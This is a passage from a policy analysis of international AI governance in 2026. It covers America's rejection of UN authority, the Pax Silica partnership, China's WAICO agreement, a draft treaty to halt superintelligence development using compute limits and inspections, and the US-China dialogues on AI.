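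Dispersed governance also has independent support. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the existing set of institutions instead of consolidating them. It also recommends that they involve as many interested parties as each task requires, and that poorer countries have better access to the bodies that write AI standards. The paper therefore argues against one central organization, but it offers little support for a government that wants to choose its partners.

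The third worry is that rivals could capture the body. In the General Assembly each state has one vote, and developing countries often negotiate as the "Group of 77 and China". If a body had the same rules and real authority, other states could outvote the United States on technology that American companies had built. Washington has a plausible reason to fear this, although the Panel is a weak example. It has two American and two Chinese members, and Secretary-General António Guterres said that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. Lovelace complained that the selection was not transparent.

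The usual objection to staying out of international bodies is that it makes them easier to capture. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, reads the plan as accepting this point, since the plan calls for active American participation so that China does not fill the gap. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* treats the plan's instruction to work inside these bodies as central to the contest with China, and notes that the administration's attitude to them has been inconsistent and often hostile. The US vote against the Panel seems to conflict with the plan's advice.

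Washington could reply that it should work inside technical bodies, where American expertise carries weight, and stay out of those where a majority of states decides. That position would be consistent, but the risk of capture depends on the voting rules, which founders can choose. The IMF weights votes largely by economic size, which gives the United States a veto over its most important decisions. An AI organization with similar rules would be much harder for a rival to capture, though states with little voting power might see little reason to join.

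The last premise is that partnerships among chosen states achieve more than universal organizations do. The administration has tried to demonstrate this by building such partnerships.

### Pax Silica and the export programme

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. India joined in February 2026. The European Union signed on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) includes secure silicon supplies and new business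 opportunities among its reasons. By August there were 25 signatories.

Members sign a declaration on coordinating their economic security. They aim to depend less on vulnerable suppliers, expand production in countries they trust and encourage investment in one another's industries. China, the obvious supplier of concern, is not a founding member. At a meeting in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced Pax Pass, a project for members that ship valuable AI components through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

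A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August. They commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). So the United States has sponsored an international text on how governments should regulate AI, though one that calls for light regulation.

The export programme is the other half of the strategy. Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, models, software, applications and technical standards. Federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, help arrange foreign deals that meet American security requirements. The plan offers these packages to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". In New Delhi the administration added a Tech Corps of volunteer experts and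 new finance for developing countries, some of it through the World Bank, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

In these arrangements the United States does three of a sponsor's four jobs. It calls the meetings, helps to finance the deals and recruits members. It does not do the fourth, which is to submit its own companies to an authority shared with the other members, so it leads without centralizing authority. On the four-step scale, Pax Silica is closest to a forum, though it also involves a good deal of business.

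Free riding is a small problem here, because Washington can withhold its chips, models and finance. The Action Plan promises an alliance that would stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Washington can also put pressure on allies. If they sell a rival the equipment that Washington has refused to sell, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. This approach is closer to Gilpin's enforcer than to Kindleberger's generous leader.

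Members of Pax Silica are still subject to decisions made in Washington. Shortly before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require American licences for advanced AI chips going to data centres in Singapore, a founding signatory, and in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop China and other adversaries from using the chips remotely.

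The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* objects that the Action Plan describes partners mostly as customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. Helberg instead presents the partnership as a way for members to say no to "weaponised dependency", as Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) puts it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a country that buys American chips to avoid relying on China becomes less exposed to Beijing but more exposed to Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe is poorly placed to bargain over such terms because it lacks a coherent industrial policy for semiconductors, even though the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip production depends on.

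This partly supports the fourth premise. Pax Silica went from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, and supply chains suit a partnership of selected states because a mine or chip plant in one member country is useful even if outsiders do nothing. Export controls can also slow a Chinese developer without China's consent, which no treaty can do. But neither programme limits what American laboratories may build or gives other governments a way to check. The premise compares a working partnership with a central body that does not exist, and the partnership does not attempt either of those functions.

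### What exactly Washington refuses

American statements tend to conflate three refusals that have different consequences. The best documented is the refusal of UN authority, which appears with little qualification in statements by Kratsios and Lovelace and in the February vote.

The evidence is mixed on whether the United States rejects all global rules. Kratsios told the Council that he wanted American AI to become a "global gold standard". MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying in New Delhi that American companies should succeed in open competition "rather than imposing global standards". The Action Plan calls for worldwide adoption of American standards and for groups of states to adopt shared controls on AI technology, without "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The word "sole" leaves some room for treaties. These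 positions suggest that the government accepts common rules if it writes them, or if they spread through markets and export licences.

Fear of authoritarian influence over an organization is a reason to deny it authority, but that fear does not justify refusing reciprocal commitments with China, since either government can stop complying if the other cheats. The United States made such agreements with the Soviet Union, and it discussed AI guardrails with China in the autumn of 2026.

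An organization outside the UN, with a small membership and weighted votes, would address the first refusal and much of the fear of capture. It would still fail if the administration rejected every outside limit on American companies. Kratsios's remarks suggest it would, but they leave open whether he would accept limits that Washington had helped write and could veto.

### How lasting the refusal might be

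The position belongs to one administration more than to the country. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted that the American tone at the Security Council in September 2025 differed from earlier statements. At the same meeting, the Greek prime minister credited the United States with launching a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which also dates from the Biden years.

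Trump's own statements have also varied. In early November 2026, about two weeks before the Shenzhen speech, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). A president could consistently accept domestic guardrails and oppose international ones. His condition about China suggests an argument for a deal, since an agreement that restrained both countries would not put the United States behind. He has not made that argument in public.

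Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can pass domestic rules and fund international programmes, but it cannot make the president negotiate. A strong domestic law might still help later, because the United States would have less to give up by accepting similar international rules.

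By contrast, Business Standard reports that some members of Congress want stricter export controls. These members could support tough rules on AI and still oppose any organization that includes China.

Treaties face a further obstacle. The Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Democrats would therefore need Republican support even for a treaty that their whole party favoured. Some kinds of organization are easier to join. A president can send delegates to a forum without asking the Senate, and in 1945 Congress approved IMF membership with an ordinary act. But inspectors with a right to enter American data centres would need a firm basis in American law, so the domestic obstacles are greatest for the most centralized bodies.

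Commitments made by the easier routes are also easier to leave. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor could return to the UN process as quickly as he turned against it. Other governments have seen the United States lead a UN resolution on AI and then, less than two years later, vote against a panel of scientists. They would have good reason to ask whether a new American commitment would outlast the president who made it.

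## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments that doubt American commitments can now join a Chinese organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Because the United States has no part in it, WAICO is the clearest test so far of what one great power can build alone.

### From a Chinese initiative to a founding treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, writes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that two of these principles laid the groundwork. The first was respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The second was that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN framework to narrow the gap between countries.

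China then took the theme of development to the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capabilities. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily. The American-led resolution that year had attracted fewer sponsors.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organization on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, three days after President Trump unveiled his AI Action Plan. The conference released a rival plan the same day as Li's speech, which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that the organization would begin by drafting technical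 and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that his government was stepping up its preparations by the following June. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry published a draft of the agreement and took public comments until 15 July. The signing took place the next day, so the comments are very unlikely to have changed the text.

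Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most through their ambassadors or other diplomats in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, according to Yicai (2026), which did not name the latest member.

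China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founder to ratify it and that the organization was still preparing for full operations. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more. WAICO has no Council to adopt a budget until the agreement takes effect, and in August it had not yet settled its leadership.

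### What the agreement provides

According to an article-by-article analysis by the international law professor Magliveras (2026), Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four aims: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to expand cooperation openly and without discrimination, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 confines the organization to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build skills, and encourage joint research and open-source development. It should also "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and promote convergence with the UN's work.

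The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual session, taking fair geographical spread into account. It can also set up working groups and admit outside states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

Members decide by consensus if they can. Otherwise, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founders ratify, at least 26 must attend, and 18 votes could carry a decision if only 26 members voted. China has no veto under this rule and would need 12 allies to block a proposal if all 38 voted.

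The rule is less reassuring at the start, because WAICO can begin work with three members, which makes the quorum two. Magliveras worries that a single vote could then be enough. Two-thirds of two votes means both, so this could happen only if one of the two states abstained and the Council didn't count abstentions. But the broader concern is sound, because the agreement leaves much of the detail to rules of procedure and financial regulations that the Council has yet to write. China has secured a vote on them by ratifying first, and founders that take a year or two to ratify may find the rules already in place.

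Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Union, the UN agency for international mail, sorts its members into ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council can adjust dues for a country's wealth and level of development. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept contributions from outside governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organization's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a donor if the other members agreed.

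Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria beyond the Council's approval. A member can leave by giving written notice of its departure date at least a year ahead, but it still owes any unpaid dues.

### No authority over frontier AI

The articles that Magliveras describes give WAICO no power over the development of frontier models. It cannot inspect a data centre, require a company to test a model, delay a release or penalize a government that ignores its advice. It is also limited to civilian purposes, which excludes military AI.

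The Council can outvote a member state, but it does not seem to have reached the third step of centralization, authority to set rules. A majority can bind members only within WAICO's powers, which are to align, coordinate and build consensus. None of these powers obliges a member to change its own law. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without another treaty, but that seems doubtful under the present text.

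WAICO will therefore belong on the second step once it has a working secretariat. It will have more formal structure than the UN's Global Dialogue, including dues and its own legal status, but no more authority over governments or companies.

Beijing still makes the decisions that matter most to members. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download their models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A restriction would affect every other WAICO member, and none of them would have a vote on it. Members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, are in much the same position when Washington changes its chip rules.

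### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists the 37 states that had signed by early August:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
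| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States did not sign, nor did any other member of the G7, any member of the European Union, or any of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica. India's absence is more telling, because India often speaks for developing countries and belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that some observers think WAICO grew out of. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, also BRICS members, did not sign either.

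Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there about using AI against fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand is not on the August list. Nigeria and Chile, two of the middle powers drafting strict AI rules of their own, are not on the list either.

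A Chinese government-linked centre, cited by SESEC, estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China has almost all of their advanced AI. It is the only frontier AI state among them, and SESEC says most of the others have limited technological capability. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about 175 billion dollars, in 2025.

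Part of what China brings is its AI models, according to Chatham House. Just before the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In August it ranked third on the Vals Index, which compares leading models, behind two from Anthropic. Its weights are open, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

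Countries could join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). He also signed the American-backed statement in favour of light regulation of AI. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows.

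Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all founders of WAICO, have a particular reason to want a second supplier. They would need American licences for advanced chips under the rule the US Commerce Department issued in November.

### The case for WAICO

Supporters first argue that most developing countries have had little influence over the rules for a technology that will affect them, and that WAICO gives each of them a vote in a permanent institution. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needed a seat at the table. He called WAICO a natural development of China's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI, and offered to host its regional office for Central Asia.

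They also expect practical help. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of China's 37 partners even if non-members receive none. But 27 trained officials a year could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists.

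Open models may be worth more than the training. A university in Senegal or Pakistan can adapt one to local languages and run it on its own machines, without sending its data abroad or paying an American company for every use. Guterres praised China's open-source development as valuable for the world and called open models essential for wide access.

Open models are also closer to a true public good than anything else on offer, since a country can use Kimi K3 without joining anything. This benefits the world but gives governments little reason to join WAICO. Training and cooperation centres give them more reason to join, because China can reserve these for its partners.

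Guangming Daily's commentary presents WAICO as a remedy for fragmented governance and contrasts it with countries that build "digital walls" and exclusive technology circles. It cites the early ratification as proof that China did not found the organization for show. Ratifying within four months is some evidence of commitment, although the agreement requires very little of China.

### Criticisms and replies

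Critics of WAICO mostly worry that it will spread Chinese standards under an international name. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, makes this argument in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute of Asian studies. China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the digital sphere within its borders. Caster argues that in practice this means deferring to state control of information and setting aside human rights law.

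Caster thinks WAICO can make Chinese approaches look like normal international practice without replacing existing institutions. It can do this by training officials, convening governments and coordinating research, and its members can then promote those approaches in more influential bodies. Caster wants Europe to treat Serbia's membership as a warning.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. A government that builds its public services on a Chinese model may also adopt the developers' assumptions about safety and acceptable content, whatever the WAICO Council decides.

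Defenders can point out that China has one vote among many, and that Brazil and Kenya have shown they can write their own AI rules. Users can also retrain an open model, which they cannot do with a closed American one, and the American export programme is also meant to spread American standards. These are valid points about fairness, but they do not answer Caster, who is describing influence that works without votes. His argument is still a forecast, because WAICO has not started work.

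Others object that WAICO offers development in place of safety. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building members' capabilities, matching supply and demand, and supporting the UN. Blablová observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI to states that lack it. She adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Spreading such models quickly, without rules for testing them, could increase the danger that the fourth aim in Article 2 is meant to reduce.

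China replies that it cares about both. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and China says that AI must stay under human control. Chatham House comments that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A better reply is that a country can't enforce safety rules without people who understand AI, so training may have to come first. Blablová herself sees a possible benefit if WAICO encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models. Because those models are widely used abroad, the testing would make the whole system safer. The agreement allows this but doesn't require any member to do it.

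She also writes that, on present evidence, WAICO looks mostly like a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Xi's pledges in Shanghai support this view, because they are commitments by the Chinese government, which would not need WAICO to carry them out.

Another objection is that WAICO sits outside the UN. Magliveras believes that the UN should be the one to regulate AI and that newcomers are trying to usurp its role. He also reports a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. A group of nearly 40 states that has agreed on a position in Shanghai could certainly carry weight in the General Assembly.

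But the agreement lists convergence with the UN among WAICO's functions, and many international bodies work outside the UN without harming it. Magliveras also sees no prospect that the UN's current AI initiatives will produce binding law. Guterres's attendance suggests that he would rather have WAICO close to the UN than competing with it, but it is weaker evidence that he favours a Chinese lead. His warning about a handful of countries applies to China as well as the United States, and in Shanghai he said that the UN would soon propose its own global AI development fund. He also called for standards on model testing, risk identification and liability that countries would mutually recognize, which goes well beyond WAICO's announced plans.

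### What one sponsor was enough for

China went from a proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year. It called the meetings, hosted the signing, recruited the members and promised most of the early benefits. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". If two more founders ratify the treaty, WAICO will show that a single great power can create a permanent AI organization despite the indifference or hostility of another.

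We cannot learn from WAICO whether a central AI body needs a great-power sponsor, because it had one. Its success would also be a relatively easy kind, which theorists of public goods would expect one rich state to achieve alone.

China never tried to give WAICO authority, so there is little evidence that WAICO lacks it because the United States is absent. The 2023 initiative made national sovereignty a founding principle, and an organization built on that principle has no grounds for inspecting its members' laboratories. WAICO therefore tests whether one great power can found a body, but it provides little evidence about whether that power could centralize the field if it wanted to.

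The two frontier AI states, the United States and China, both defend national sovereignty. The United States rejects global governance of AI on those grounds, while China sponsors an international organization. Neither has offered to put its own companies under such an organization.

China's ability to keep attracting members depends partly on its AI industry. Limits on foreign downloads would make its models less appealing. In her contribution to the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out that a company that gives its model away cannot charge much for it, and that fierce competition has already squeezed Chinese developers' profits. If they ran short of money, they might release fewer models or keep the best ones proprietary. The Chinese state could subsidize them, but it would then be paying for the open models as well as the organization.

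### The problem of two rival centres

WAICO exists alongside a group of American-led arrangements. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's comparison between a multilateral, open-source path centered on WAICO and a diverging American-led path that relies on export controls and small, exclusive groups. The description flatters China, but officials in Washington would probably agree that there are two camps.

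A second centre makes it harder to build a single one. Keohane found that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and this applies to rival institutions too. Once WAICO has staff, a building and a programme of meetings, its members will be reluctant to close it in favour of something new. A merger would also reopen the questions that a sponsor settles first, such as where the headquarters should be and how members vote. China would have to give up the advantages of being founder and host.

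Technical standards could deepen the split. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists harmonizing standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO's members adopt one set of standards and buyers of American packages adopt another, companies on both sides will design their products to fit, and a common set will become harder to agree on each year.

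Governments can also use one centre as leverage against the other. If one organization proposes strict limits on models that could help make weapons, a member that dislikes the limits can threaten to put its effort into the other organization, which has no such limits. Each sponsor then has a reason to require little of its organization's members, and WAICO's agreement already requires very little.

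However, competition may serve poorer countries well, since both Washington and Beijing now offer them training and finance. States in both camps, such as Kazakhstan and Georgia, could carry ideas between them, though neither country has much influence over Washington or Beijing. WAICO's rules would allow the United States or the European Union to attend as an observer without joining. Two organizations could also recognize each other's tests, as Guterres proposed for national standards, without merging.

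The harm from the rivalry probably depends on the function. Having two sources of training is no worse than having one and may be better, but having two sets of technical standards is wasteful. In principle, division does the most harm to limits on frontier development, but so far neither camp has tried to impose any. WAICO cannot be the main obstacle to such limits. The American refusal extends to a purely advisory UN panel and would probably continue if WAICO disappeared.

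If Washington and Beijing came to want common limits, WAICO would be an awkward place to agree on them. The United States would have one vote among 38 or more in an organization that its rival had founded and hosted, and whose first rules China had helped write. China would have similar objections to an American standards body. The two would more likely need an institution that neither had founded to compete with the other.

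## The case for joint sponsorship by the United States and China

If neither the United States nor China will accept an AI organization the other has founded, they could found one together. Supporters of this idea think neither government can sponsor an effective body alone, because the other could undermine it by staying out.

Suppose an inspection agency costs 100 and is worth 120 to each government once both take part. If they split the cost, each gains 70, so money is a minor obstacle. Cheating is a more serious one. Suppose a secret AI project would be worth 200 to one government while its rival held back, and nothing if the rival discovered it. That government could then expect to gain more by cheating than by complying, unless the chance of discovery was above 65 per cent. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend mainly on how well each could detect cheating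 by the other.

### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

The fullest version of the proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They want governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

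Under the draft, governments would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The draft's limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the draft's limit by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Governments would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors.

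The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take a ninth as many, and the same chips could train it in about 11 weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that such a restriction would normally be a bad idea.

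An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that would run the system day to day. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

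Council members would also pay the whole regular budget. The two governments would therefore do all four of a sponsor's jobs, including submitting their own companies to the rules, which neither does in Pax Silica or WAICO. The organization would be at the top of the centralization scale.

### How each side would check the other

Under the draft, both governments would keep using satellites and other intelligence, so neither would have to trust the other or even rely on the technical body. Every party would have to register its large chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

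Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site before a training run above 10²² operations could begin, and either side could withhold its written approval. The inspectors would check that the developer used only approved techniques, and they could not take data away. To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

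The draft's inspection rules have two weak points. First, the Council would approve challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of cheating. Since the Council acts by consensus, this rule on its own would let either founder block an inspection of its own territory. Second, the draft allows gentler checks on sensitive sites such as military data centres. That would make the draft easier for generals to accept, but a government planning to cheat would probably choose one of those sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal checks might look unfair.

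### Why the draft puts these two states at the centre

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore needs both countries, and eventually almost every other country. Scher and colleagues expect that the two could persuade most other states to join by offering security and access to computing power, and could use sanctions against some that refused. They also want only a few governments in control so that the rules can change quickly.

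These are good reasons to think that both countries must take part, but they could join a treaty that other governments had written. The stronger reason for joint sponsorship is that the draft would let each country's inspectors into the other's most valuable laboratories, and neither government seems likely to accept such terms without having negotiated them. The case is therefore strong for limits on frontier development, but much weaker for a forum or a scientific panel, since the UN has already created both without either country in the lead.

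The authors concede that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency. The United States and China have since taken some steps that could count as such measures.

### The September understanding

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington.

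The American and Chinese official texts nearly match. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same commitments from the Chinese version.

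The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The American name is misleading because the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general, not only the future systems that the draft treaty would prohibit.

These texts do not require either government to limit or inspect anything. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Almost two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

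A channel could still be useful if an AI system from one country attacked a bank or power grid in the other, because a prompt call might prevent the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

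### The claims from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not list any. That day Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed robust regulation, so the guardrails are unlikely to be demanding.

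The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention guardrails. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

Bessent announced the military understanding the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes it as covering "any military decisions" AI makes, and later as a rule that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The difference matters because a drone that selects its own target might break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement either, and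 neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The November claims are more ambitious than the September ones, but the evidence for them is weaker. In September both governments published almost the same words, while the evidence for November is an undefined phrase and one American official's description. The two leaders may well have agreed on more than their governments published, but other states cannot hold them to unwritten promises.

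Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them that day for a declaration that does have an official text. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders commit to reforming the UN to respond better to global challenges and serve its basic mission of peace and security. They do not mention AI or propose a specific reform. International Business Times' *UN Reform, ICC Criticism And Nuclear Dialogue* (2026) calls the substance unclear.

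In the declaration, the leaders describe state consent as "of paramount importance" and warn the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The three governments are defending themselves against outside authority. Their promise of reform could leave an opening for a central AI body, and they could still consent to AI inspections by treaty, but nothing in the declaration suggests that they want to.

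### Rivalry and export controls

The most immediate objection to joint sponsorship is that the two countries are trying to beat each other. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

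Defenders of the draft can reply that countries write inspection rules because they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Export controls could also become part of a bargain. Under the draft, members would direct them at countries outside the agreement, so China would help enforce the controls instead of being their target.

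However, better inspections would not settle a disagreement about the main danger. Bessent believes that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up that lead under their draft agreement, because they think superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it. An American president who agreed with Bessent would have reason to reject the draft even if China could never cheat. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange good practices for testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports no commitment to slow development.

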